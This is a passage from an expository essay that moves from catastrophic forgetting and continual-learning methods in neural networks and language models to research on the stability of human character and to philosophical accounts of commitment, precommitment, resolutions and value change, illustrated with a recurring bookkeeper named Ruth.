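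Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a way round this in 2005. In their model, a synapse is either weak or strong, and some synapses flip between the two states more easily than others. A new synapse flips easily, but it becomes harder to flip if later experiences push it towards the state it is already in. The network can then pick up new memories in the synapses that flip easily while keeping old ones in the more rigid synapses. Such models are called *synaptic consolidation* models, and they inspired a method for artificial neural networks.

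An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *elastic weight consolidation*, a method for training a network on a task B after it has learned a task A. The network reduces not only its loss on B but this larger sum:

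L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and L_B(θ) is the loss on task B. The sum runs over every weight i, where θᵢ is the weight's present value and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of training on A. The squared difference grows as a weight moves away from its old value. Fᵢ, the weight's *Fisher information*, measures how strongly a small change in that weight would alter the network's answers on task A. The experimenter chooses λ to set how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

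The effect is like tying each weight to its old value with a spring. Important weights get stiff springs, and weights that A hardly uses can move freely. The method thus supplies a pull-back, as described in the first section. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on a series of handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The network stayed much more accurate on the earlier tasks than an ordinary network did. One network also learned several Atari games in turn, though it didn't play them as well as separate networks trained on one game each.

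However, the method doesn't account for redundancy. Suppose a network's answer is x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are now weights with the values (3, 1). Both weights affect the answer equally, so let F be 1 for each, and let λ be 1. The penalty for the harmless change to (1, 3) is then ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4, while the penalty for the harmful change to (3, 2) is only ½. The formula penalises each weight's change separately, even when the changes cancel. A version with a number for every pair of weights would give the right penalties, 0 and ½. But a network with a million weights has a trillion such pairs, which is why Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the simpler form.

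Each new task also adds its own springs. If the network learns a hundred tasks, few weights will still be able to move far enough to learn the next one.

### Two ways to fail

A learner has to change enough to learn new things, but if it changes too easily it loses what it knew. Stephen Grossberg, who built mathematical models of the brain, named this the *stability-plasticity dilemma* in the 1980s. Ashby's earlier homeostat had the second problem, since it lost each adaptation when it made the next.

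Artificial networks have the same weakness. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to single digits and then to add 2. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the first. People who learn a new set of sums may get a little confused, but they don't lose the old ones like this. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect *catastrophic interference*, and most researchers now call it *catastrophic forgetting*.

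The network forgets the first set because the same weights serve both tasks. While it trains on the second set, nothing in its loss depends on the first, so the weights change to fit the new sums regardless of the effect on the old ones. The simplest remedy is to keep mixing old examples into the training. This often works well, but somebody has to keep the old examples, and training takes longer as they pile up.

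Driscoll and colleagues taught two of their mice a third wall pattern and then a fourth, and the mice learned the new turns while still getting the old ones right. Neurons that responded to the new patterns were more likely than others to have responded to the old ones within the previous ten days, so new learning was not confined to unused neurons. The neurons' roles did not change faster from day to day while the mice were learning. The researchers think that drift may make it easier to add new associations, though two mice are not much evidence for this.

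The opposite failure, losing the ability to learn, took longer to attract attention because researchers usually trained a network once and then stopped. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues studied it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained networks to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, such as two kinds of animal, and repeated this with thousands of pairs in turn. They tested each network only on the pair it had just learned, so forgetting earlier pairs didn't affect its score. With some common settings, accuracy fell from about 89% on an early pair to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler model can achieve.

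These networks had become less able to learn, a failure called *loss of plasticity*. Many of their units had stopped responding to any input, their weights had grown large, and the units that still worked had become less varied. Networks start with small random weights, and this early variety seems to help them learn. Ordinary training reduces this variety without restoring it.

Dohare and colleagues found that they could prevent the decline in plasticity by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to fresh random weights. A new unit has no effect on the output at first, so it doesn't disrupt what the network is doing. But the method measures usefulness on the current task. A unit that is necessary for an old skill may look useless while the network is learning something else, and resetting it would then cause forgetting.

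### Why some training forgets less

Large language models, which learn to write by predicting text, made the problem practical. A company trains such a model once at great expense and then trains it further for particular jobs, which may make it worse at others.

There are two common ways to do the further training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate answers written by someone else. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared the two methods in *RL's Razor* (2025), using language models and a simulated robot arm. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had usually forgotten less.

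One explanation is that most tasks can be solved in many ways, and reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the new task counts both B and C as correct. Reinforcement learning can eliminate A and keep B and C in their old proportion, at 60% and 40%. Supervised training on examples that all give C as the answer will instead push the model towards answering C every time.

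The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. It is the average of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. Here it is 0.69 for reinforcement and 1.61 for imitation, so imitation has moved the model more than twice as far for the same success.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much a model would forget about other tasks. To check whether the distance mattered or something else about reinforcement, they trained a small image-classifying network to imitate the correct answers closest to its original ones. It forgot even less than it did with reinforcement. The distance therefore seems to matter more than the method, although the researchers could not explain why moving further on one task should make a model forget more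 about others.

This is another example of redundancy. Many settings of a network solve the new task, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 4. A learner that picks the settings nearest to its current ones is less likely to disrupt its other behaviour.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large store of small memory slots. When it learned new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on a set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all of its weights on the same facts. Like elastic weight consolidation, this method protects what the model already knows, but it does so by leaving most of the network unchanged rather than by penalising changes to important weights.

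In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues showed a model an example of a good answer, let it answer in its own words, and then trained the same model to respond that way without the example. This let the model learn from demonstrations while staying close to what it would have said anyway. It forgot much less than it did with ordinary imitation, and it learned several skills one after another without getting worse at earlier ones.

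These experiments measured skills and knowledge, which a model might keep even while further training changed its values. They also covered at most a few rounds of training. Keeping a model close to its previous version limits how much it changes in one round, but if each round starts where the last one ended, nothing keeps the model close to the first version, and small changes could add up to a large one over many rounds.

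## How stable is human character?

Brains and artificial networks can keep a skill while their parts change. Aristotle made a similar claim about moral character. He held that a virtue such as honesty is a *hexis*, a firm state that a person acquires by practice, and contrasted it with passing conditions such as being hot or cold. He wrote that people become just by doing just things, as builders become builders by building. A person can still lose a *hexis*, such as health, which Aristotle counted as one.

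He also thought that good conduct wasn't enough to make someone virtuous. Virtuous people have to know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm state of character. If Ruth's honesty is a virtue in this sense, she should still be honest decades later, and she should be honest at home and in shops as well as with her clients' books. Either prediction could be false, and psychologists have collected evidence on both.

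### What psychologists measure

Suppose three bookkeepers score 3, 5 and 7 on a test of honesty at twenty, and 5, 7 and 9 at fifty. Their average has risen by 2, which psychologists call *mean-level change*. But the three are still in the same order, which is called *rank-order stability*. Researchers usually measure this with the correlation between the earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1 means that the later scores rise in an exact straight line with the earlier ones, as they do here, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship between them. If the scores had gone from 3, 5 and 7 to 7, 5 and 3, the average would have stayed the same while the order reversed.

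*Consistency across situations* is the separate question of whether the bookkeeper who is most honest about cash is also the most honest about expenses.

Most long-term studies measure broad personality traits, often the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Conscientiousness includes diligence and reliability, so it overlaps with what people value in Ruth, but a conscientious person can still steal. These studies therefore test Aristotle's claim only indirectly. They also differ from a recovery test, since people may keep the same rank relative to others only because nothing has disturbed them much.

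### Following people for years

In *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined 3,217 correlations from 152 studies that had measured the same people more than once, and adjusted them to a common interval of 6.7 years between measurements. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age thirty, and it levelled off at about 0.74 between fifty and seventy. The continued rise after thirty counts against James's view that character has set like plaster by that age.

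Newer evidence puts the levelling-off earlier. In *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues combined studies published since 2005. Their analysis of rank-order stability covered 189 samples and 178,503 people. Stability rose through early life but increased little after age twenty-five. James may have been roughly right about when people stop becoming more stable, but they keep changing after that.

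Stability may fall again in old age. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found this in two large national surveys and attributed it to changes in health. They warned that researchers can miss the fall if they leave out people who drop out of later rounds, since those people's health has often changed.

Average trait levels also change. Across 276 samples with 242,542 people, Bleidorn and colleagues found that people tend to become more mature as they age, with an especially steady rise in emotional stability. Ruth could become calmer over the years and still keep her place among her friends if they became calmer by the same amount.

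### From ten years to a lifetime

The longest study, by contrast, found almost no correlation between ratings of character in adolescence and in old age. In 1950, teachers in Scotland rated 1,208 children, aged about fourteen, on six characteristics such as perseverance and conscientiousness. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced as many of them as they could 63 years later, and 174 rated themselves on the same characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to do the same. After the researchers excluded three people with dementia, the correlations between the teachers' ratings and the later ones ranged from −0.14 to 0.12. For "dependability", a single score based on all six characteristics, they were −0.04 and −0.02.

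A more complicated analysis, which tried to remove the biases of each group of raters, gave estimates of 0.26 for stability of moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness. Only the first was statistically significant, and Harris and colleagues said the method relied on strong assumptions.

Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, suspected that the earlier result was partly due to how the characteristics were measured, because each was rated with a single question, answered by different people at the two ages. In their own study, 1,795 Americans described themselves in high school and again fifty years later. The average correlation between the two descriptions across ten traits was 0.23, or 0.31 after the researchers corrected for measurement error.

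The Scottish ratings were imprecise. Even at seventy-seven, people's ratings of their own conscientiousness correlated at only 0.39 with ratings by someone close to them. If the teachers were about as accurate, a perfectly stable trait would have produced a correlation of about 0.4. A true correlation of 0.3 would have shown up as about 0.12, which is hard to tell from zero with 171 people. But most of the Scottish correlations were even lower, so measurement error may not fully explain them. Using different raters also doesn't always hide stability. In a study in Hawaii, teachers' ratings of children predicted how those children described themselves forty years later, with correlations of 0.25 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for extraversion.

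Personality can be highly stable over ten years and still have low stability over a lifetime, because small changes accumulate. Replication Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021) estimated a one-year correlation of 0.96 from early studies. If each year's change is independent of the last, the correlation after n years is 0.96^n, which is about 0.66 after ten years, 0.13 after fifty and 0.08 after 63. This is the rule from the first section, with a = 0.96. The model pulls everyone back towards the same average, so their original differences eventually disappear.

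People may instead have different points to which they return. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, combined random events with two sources of stability: lasting influences such as genes, and the ways in which people and their surroundings shape each other. Ruth, for instance, chooses firms that suit an honest bookkeeper. In a simplified version, a share s of the differences between people never changes and the rest fades at a rate a, so the correlation after t years is

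s + (1 − s) · aᵗ

The table compares the earlier model, in which nothing is permanent, with one in which a fifth of the differences are.

| Years between measurements | s = 0, a = 0.96 | s = 0.2, a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 63 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Researchers could hardly distinguish these two models with a ten-year study. Fraley and Roberts predicted that correlations starting in adolescence would level off at about 0.20, although their data covered no more than thirty years. Damian and colleagues' result fits that prediction well, while the Scottish correlations look more like the first column.

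Even if people have set points they return to, those points can move. Damian and colleagues found that traits had shifted by an average of 0.63 standard deviations over the fifty years, mostly towards maturity. They took this as evidence against a strong set point that limits change, though they noted that the way they had to calculate the scores may have exaggerated the shift. Between 20% and 60% of people, depending on the trait, had changed by more than measurement error would easily explain.

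### The situationist challenge

The American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested Aristotle's other prediction in the 1920s. They gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat on classroom tests, lie about their own conduct, or steal coins when the children thought nobody could find out. A child who cheated in one way was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the correlations between different kinds of honesty averaged about 0.2. When they repeated nearly the same test months later, the correlation could be as high as about 0.8. The children's honesty was therefore fairly stable, but mostly within one kind of situation.

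In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research on personality traits. He concluded that correlations between measures of a trait and behaviour in a particular situation rarely rise above 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation in behaviour. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used this research to criticise Aristotelian ethics. Their position is known as *situationism*. Harman doubted that people have character traits of the ordinary kind at all. Doris accepted narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, but not a general honesty that holds across situations.

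Both philosophers also drew on experiments that changed people's circumstances slightly. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at a seminary to walk to another building to give a talk. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those told they were late.

This is strong evidence that hurry matters, but weaker evidence against stable character. Each student faced the man only once, so the experiment can't show whether the kindest students in one situation were also the kindest in another. Everyone might help less when late and still rank in the same order, as the three bookkeepers did while their scores rose. Hartshorne and May tested the same children repeatedly, so their results count more heavily against Aristotle's view.

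A defender of Aristotle can reply that Aristotle thought virtue was rare and took long practice, so we shouldn't expect it in most schoolchildren. This reply defends his account of what virtue is, but if hardly anyone has a virtue in his sense, the account is little help in predicting how ordinary people will behave.

### What stays the same?

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that a person's behavior varies between situations in a consistent pattern, which they called an *if-then profile*. Ruth might be scrupulous about money but lie to spare a friend's feelings, while a colleague pads his expenses but tells friends the blunt truth. The two could be equally honest on average and still differ reliably in which situations they are honest.

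With Jack Wright, they tested this at a summer camp for children with behaviour problems. Observers recorded how 53 children behaved over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The researchers looked at five situations, including teasing by another child and a warning from an adult. For each child, they calculated how far aggression in each situation was above or below the usual level for that situation, then compared the resulting profiles from two halves of the observations. For verbal aggression, the profiles correlated at an average of about 0.47. For example, one child was regularly more aggressive than others when adults warned him, and another was more aggressive when children approached him in a friendly way. Profiles for some other behaviours were much less stable.

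William Fleeson's reply kept the idea of a general trait but redefined it as a person's whole distribution of momentary behaviour, with a stable centre and spread. In three studies published in 2001, he had people report their behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. A typical person showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait during that time, so even shy people were sometimes outgoing. Yet when Fleeson split the reports into halves, each person's average was almost the same in both. People also differed reliably in how much their behaviour varied.

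These results are compatible with the low correlations that Mischel found. If any two single acts correlate at 0.2, the average of 25 acts correlates with the average of another 25 at

(25 × 0.2) / (1 + 24 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86

because the accidents of each occasion tend to cancel out. Both sides can therefore be right, since they are predicting different things. But people's routines may account for part of this steadiness. Someone who spends both weeks in the same office with the same colleagues meets similar situations in each, and the average might shift if she changed jobs.

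Both replies find something stable, but it isn't quite what Aristotle described. Someone with a stable if-then profile may regularly be dishonest in one kind of situation, and someone with a stable distribution of behavior may occasionally be dishonest in any situation. A bookkeeper who handles a thousand payments a year and steals one is honest 99.9% of the time. He could keep up that average for decades, but nobody would say he has the virtue of honesty.

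The difference matters to the family who want Ruth to manage their trust. They can learn little from her average about how she would handle a large sum that nobody else was checking. Her profile would help if it included a similar situation, but she may never have been in one. Mischel and Shoda proposed that profiles come from a stable network of beliefs, goals and feelings, and that each situation activates parts of it. The family could make a better guess if they knew how Ruth would see the trust and that she cared about the people who depended on it. This approach is closer to Aristotle's view that an honest person's reasons would carry over to new situations. The camp study didn't test whether they do.

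### When is someone no longer the same person?

When Ruth's friends say that she is still the same person, they could be thinking of her memories, tastes or morals. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies of which kinds of change people think matter most.

In the first study, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car accident. Depending on the version, he either thinks and acts as before or loses one ability. Participants then rated the claim that he is still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

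| What Jim loses | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his past | 3.7 |
| All desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

The midpoint of the scale was 4, so even in the last case people on average only leaned towards saying he was no longer Jim.

In another study, 209 people rated how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. Moral traits scored an average of 61%, other personality traits 52% and memories 39%. A pill that cured psychopathy scored 74%, so improvements counted as well as losses. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, compared with 22% for memories of commuting. Being unable to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols think people care most about the traits that affect relationships, because they need to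 know whom they can trust.

In the last study, which was closer to ordinary life, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when the friend was twenty-five. Moral changes again scored highest, at 62%, compared with 45% for personality and 36% for memory. Rarity probably doesn't explain this, because participants tended to give rarer changes lower scores.

Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* notes that these cases were all hypothetical. Strohminger and Nichols therefore also surveyed relatives of people with diseases that damage the brain or nerves. Relatives were most likely to feel that a patient had become a stranger when the patient's moral behaviour had changed, and memory loss mattered much less.

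The pattern also depends on who is judging. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a test for psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, and sometimes none. These judgements show which changes people would notice and care about, but not how often such changes happen. A friend who hasn't seen Ruth for forty years might call her the same person because she still seems honest, even though the friend has never seen her handle a client's money.

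## What holds a commitment in place when preferences shift, and when should it give way?

Ruth's refusal to keep books for relatives comes from a decision rather than a trait. On some evenings she would rather say yes to a cousin than have the argument, and her commitment has to survive those moments. Many such moments are predictable because people value things differently when they are close in time.

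### How a preference reverses

Suppose a client will pay Ruth either $50 on day 10 or $80 on day 12, and she values each payment at

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

This is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*. Few people discount money this steeply, but the formula keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Day on which Ruth compares them | Value of the $50 | Value of the $80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
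| 7 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 26.7 |

For a week Ruth prefers to wait for the $80. By day 8 she prefers the $50, and on day 10 she values it almost twice as much as the $80, although she has learned nothing new about either payment. On day 0, the two extra days of waiting for the $80 lower its value to her by only 15%, but on day 10 they lower it by two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way.

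Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will still follow it. If she discounts things according to how far away they are, she has to discount them at a constant rate. Suppose Ruth can have $50 on one day or $80 two days later. If each day of delay takes 10% off a payment's value, the $80 is always worth about 1.3 times as much to her as the $50, so she never changes her mind. If each day takes off 30%, she always prefers the $50, which is impatient but consistent. Strotz added that caring more about a particular date, such as looking forward to champagne on her birthday, causes no reversal because the date stays the same as it gets closer.

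### Foresight and ropes

Economists now call a chooser *naive* if she doesn't foresee her own reversals. If Ruth is naive, she plans on day 0 to wait for the $80, then takes the $50 on day 10. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees her reversals, and Strotz described two things she can do about them.

Ruth can reject any plan that she knows she won't follow, and choose the best of the rest. Suppose a second client offers her $60 on day 11, and she has to choose between the two clients on day 0. If she is naive, she compares the $60, which is worth 5.0 to her, with the first client's $80, which is worth 6.2. She turns the second client down and ends up with $50. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would get only $50 from the first client, which is worth 4.5, so she takes the $60. She doesn't need anything to hold her to this plan, because it includes no step that she would later refuse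 to take.

Ruth's other option is *precommitment*, which means removing the tempting alternative or attaching a penalty to it. On day 0, she could ask the first client to withdraw the $50. Even if she gave up $20 of the $80 in return, she would still gain by her reckoning that day, since $60 on day 12 is worth 4.6 to her. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner.

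Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its name from the most famous case of binding oneself in advance. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. The ropes and the crew held him there whatever he wanted while he listened. But a bond that holds against bad reasons for release will usually hold against good ones too. If the ship had struck a rock, the crew might have mistaken his shouts for more begging. Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because the future is uncertain and they will also give something up to keep their options open.

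### Keeping to a plan without ropes

Strotz didn't think it rational to follow a plan just because it used to be the best one. The philosopher Edward McClennen disagreed. His *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and carries it out, even if another action would suit her preferences better when the time comes, because she accepts the plan as a rule. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he thought she must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it, partly because planning saves resources that she values at both times.

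Precommitment, for instance, costs Ruth $20. If she can rely on herself to wait, she gets $80 on day 12 instead of $60. Her preference for $80 over $60 is as strong on day 10 as on day 0, so at both times she has reason to be glad if she is someone who keeps to her plans.

On day 10, though, Ruth can have $50 at once, and she values that more than either the $80 or the $60. McClennen's argument shows why she would want to be resolute, but it is less clear why she should wait once she could have the $50. Gustafsson (2022), who defends the standard theory of rational choice, devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice.

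Michael Bratman argued that people benefit from treating some questions as closed, because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own later actions. On his view, people are under a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. Ruth's commitment about relatives would then last mainly because she doesn't reopen the question.

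Temptation may make her reopen it, and for such cases Bratman added a test. The planner should consider how she will see the matter when the plan is complete, or at suitable points along the way. Warren Quinn's *self-torturer* shows why this might help. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so one more step always seems worth taking, yet the highest settings are so painful that no fortune would make up for them. His preferences don't change with time as Ruth's do, but he also needs to choose a stopping point and keep to it. If he gives it up whenever another step looks attractive, he will end up at a setting he bitterly regrets. Bratman counts this foreseeable regret as a reason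 to stop where he planned.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman replied that he may not need a plan. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web can stop at any of thousands of moments, and she only has to pick one that leaves enough time to finish it. They are probably right about the memo. A plan is more useful when the person doubts that she will stop early enough, or when other people need to know in advance what she will do.

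### Willpower

Temptation can change what people believe as well as what they want. A man who has resolved to drink less may sincerely think, once he is in the bar, that another glass will do no harm. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton (2003) asks how people manage to keep *resolutions*, which he defines as intentions that are partly meant to defeat the contrary inclinations a person expects to have.

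The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposes that people keep commitments by treating each choice as a precedent. Suppose Ruth could take $50 at once or wait two days for $80, and faced this choice every day. If she thinks only about today, she takes the $50. But if she believes that today's choice will determine all the later ones, she should add up the values of the whole series. Waiting then has the higher total value, but only if the series contains at least 25 choices. The belief that holds her commitment in place may not withstand much scrutiny. As Holton points out, many smokers quit only after several failed attempts, so a smoker has good evidence that one lapse won't determine all the later choices.

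Holton also thinks this kind of account leaves out the struggle, because keeping a resolution shouldn't take as much effort as it does if a stronger desire simply outweighs a weaker one. He proposes that willpower is a separate faculty that tires with use, like a muscle. In one of the experiments he cites, people who had made themselves eat radishes while they could see chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. This evidence has since become much weaker. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had tested for the effect with a computer task in more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. The feeling of effort is real, but it doesn't show that people have a limited supply of willpower.

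A different part of Holton's theory doesn't depend on those experiments. According to Holton's annotated *Bibliography*, a person can rationally refuse to reconsider both what she will do and what it would be best to do. The man in the bar doesn't reconsider whether another glass would be harmful, because he would change his mind if he did.

Critics doubt that this explains how he resists. Alida Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can overcome the intention not to reconsider as easily as it can overcome the intention not to drink. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that even an independent reason for the intention not to reconsider may not help, because the reasons for giving in are so vivid at the time. *How Temptation Works* argues that some people break a decision without revising it. A man may reach for the glass while still believing he has decided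 not to drink, and refusing to reconsider wouldn't have stopped him.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which you are rewarded for having a commitment, whether or not you keep it. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A perfect brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

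Most people would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, so drinking will only make you ill for a day. You know this at midnight, which makes it hard to intend to drink. Kavka concluded that we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, and here all your reasons are for having the intention.

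Accounts of commitment give different answers to the puzzle. If Ruth plans only what she will actually do, she foresees that she won't drink and loses the million. Precommitment would work, such as hiring someone to kill her unless she drank, but Kavka's rules forbid it. McClennen and David Gauthier held that it is rational for her to drink because she did well to adopt the plan, so a resolute person gets the money. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, and *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticises both men's arguments.

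By Bratman's test she should not drink the toxin, because the next evening, when she has both her health and the money, she won't regret leaving it. But if she knows at midnight that she will reason this way, she can't form the intention to drink it. Refusing to reconsider might work if she could rely on herself to refuse. But no temptation will distort her judgement in the morning, so she would be refusing to think about a choice she could judge clearly.

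Bratman's test seems to distinguish the two cases correctly, even though it costs Ruth a million dollars. Waiting gets her $80 that she will be glad to have, while drinking the toxin gets her nothing. Kavka did mention that someone could collect the money if she took such pride in keeping promises to herself that she never released herself from one. Breaking the promise would hurt her pride, so her character would give her a reason to drink in the afternoon that a decision made only for the occasion can't.

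### Can a decision give itself reasons?

Suppose Ruth loses her temper and resolves never to speak to her brother again. If the resolution itself gave her a reason to keep it, she could make a cruel act reasonable just by deciding to do it. Bratman calls this *bootstrapping* and thinks we should reject any theory that allows it.

Holton shows that good resolutions raise the same problem. A young, healthy smoker would benefit from quitting soon, but this morning's cigarette would be pleasant and do her almost no harm. It is reasonable for her to smoke it if she has resolved to stop next week, but not if she has resolved to stop today, and the resolution seems to be the only reason for the difference.

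One answer is that the resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider whether to smoke, but no reason for or against smoking the cigarette. Holton also considers the reply that breaking a resolution weakens her willpower and her confidence in it, which would be an ordinary reason not to smoke today.

Others, including Bales and Handfield (2021), disagree with most earlier writers and hold that resolutions do create reasons. Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, compares resolutions with promises, which also create reasons just because someone makes them. The comparison suggests a limit on the reasons resolutions create, since a promise to do something cruel gives a person little or no reason to do it. It also raises a difficulty, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Ruth would be both, so she could release herself whenever she felt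 tempted.

If Ruth never reconsiders the question of her brother, she may never notice that the quarrel was silly. So any account of this kind needs to say when she should reconsider. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one. Persisting would be stubborn rather than strong-willed, because the reason for the resolution was trivial and the thirst is far worse than expected.

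### The young Russian

Odysseus would thank his crew for keeping him tied to the mast once the ship had passed the Sirens, but Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who would never be grateful for being held to his earlier decision. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document.

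Most of the ways of holding a commitment fail here. McClennen required that a person be able to defend the plan from his own point of view, and the older man can't. He will regret keeping to the plan, perhaps for the rest of his life, so Bratman's test gives him no reason to follow it. His new values are stable, so he isn't giving in to a passing temptation either. Only the document and his wife's promise hold the commitment in place.

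Strotz had raised the same problem about a trust that its maker later tries to revoke. He asked at which date the maker's wishes should count, and thought the question was hard because a person over time is like an endless series of different people.

The wife may feel that only the young man could release her from her promise, and that he is gone. Surveys by Strohminger and Nichols suggest that many people would understand this. But the argument also counts against the young man. If the older man is someone else, the young man has given away another person's inheritance. If they are the same person, he would normally be free to change his mind about his own land.

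The young man has a better argument if the peasants have a rightful claim to the land, because their claim wouldn't lapse when he stopped caring about it. But then his wife should keep her promise because his ideals were right, and it would matter much less that he held them first.

### Choices that change the standards

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as having a child, change the standards by which the chooser will judge them. Suppose that Ruth at thirty would score two possible lives as follows, with made-up numbers.

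| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| By her standards now | 70 | 40 |
| By the standards she would have as a parent | 50 | 90 |

Ruth will think she chose well whether or not she has a child, because her standards will change if she has one and stay as they are if she doesn't. Paul adds that Ruth can't know what being a parent would be like for her until she is one, so she can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking which she would prefer. Paul suggests that she might instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

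One objection is that Ruth can ask other parents or look at surveys of people like her. Paul replies that she would then be using averages about other people to settle one of the most personal questions in her life. This reply isn't fully convincing, because people sensibly rely on such evidence when they choose a medical treatment whose effects they can't imagine.

But even perfect evidence would not resolve the conflict between the two rows. Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people should give some weight to their future values as well as their present ones. With these numbers, Ruth should have a child if her present standards get less than 40% of the weight. But she would probably choose different weights now than she would as a parent, and it isn't clear which choice should count. If she had bound herself at twenty never to have children, she would have been protecting standards that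 she might have been just as happy to lose.

### Working towards new values

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to treating such changes as a single leap, because people often come to value something slowly and by their own efforts. Someone might take a class in classical music because she suspects there is something good in it that she can't yet hear. Callard calls her reason *proleptic*, meaning that it rests on a vague, indirect grasp of a value she hopes to understand better. The student is often bored, but she keeps going because she blames her listening rather than the music. Unlike a resolution, which protects a person's present values from later temptations, her commitment keeps her current preferences from stopping her before she acquires the new value.

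The main difficulty is that her suspicion could be mistaken. If she treats boredom as a sign that she hasn't learned enough, she will never see it as a reason to stop, however bored she gets. A cult can use the same reasoning on its recruits by telling them that their doubts show they aren't ready to understand. She can't settle the matter by looking back, either, because by then she will have the new values and will probably approve of them. Callard shows how someone can have reasons to change her values, but we still need a way to tell growth from indoctrination.

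### Legitimate and illegitimate change

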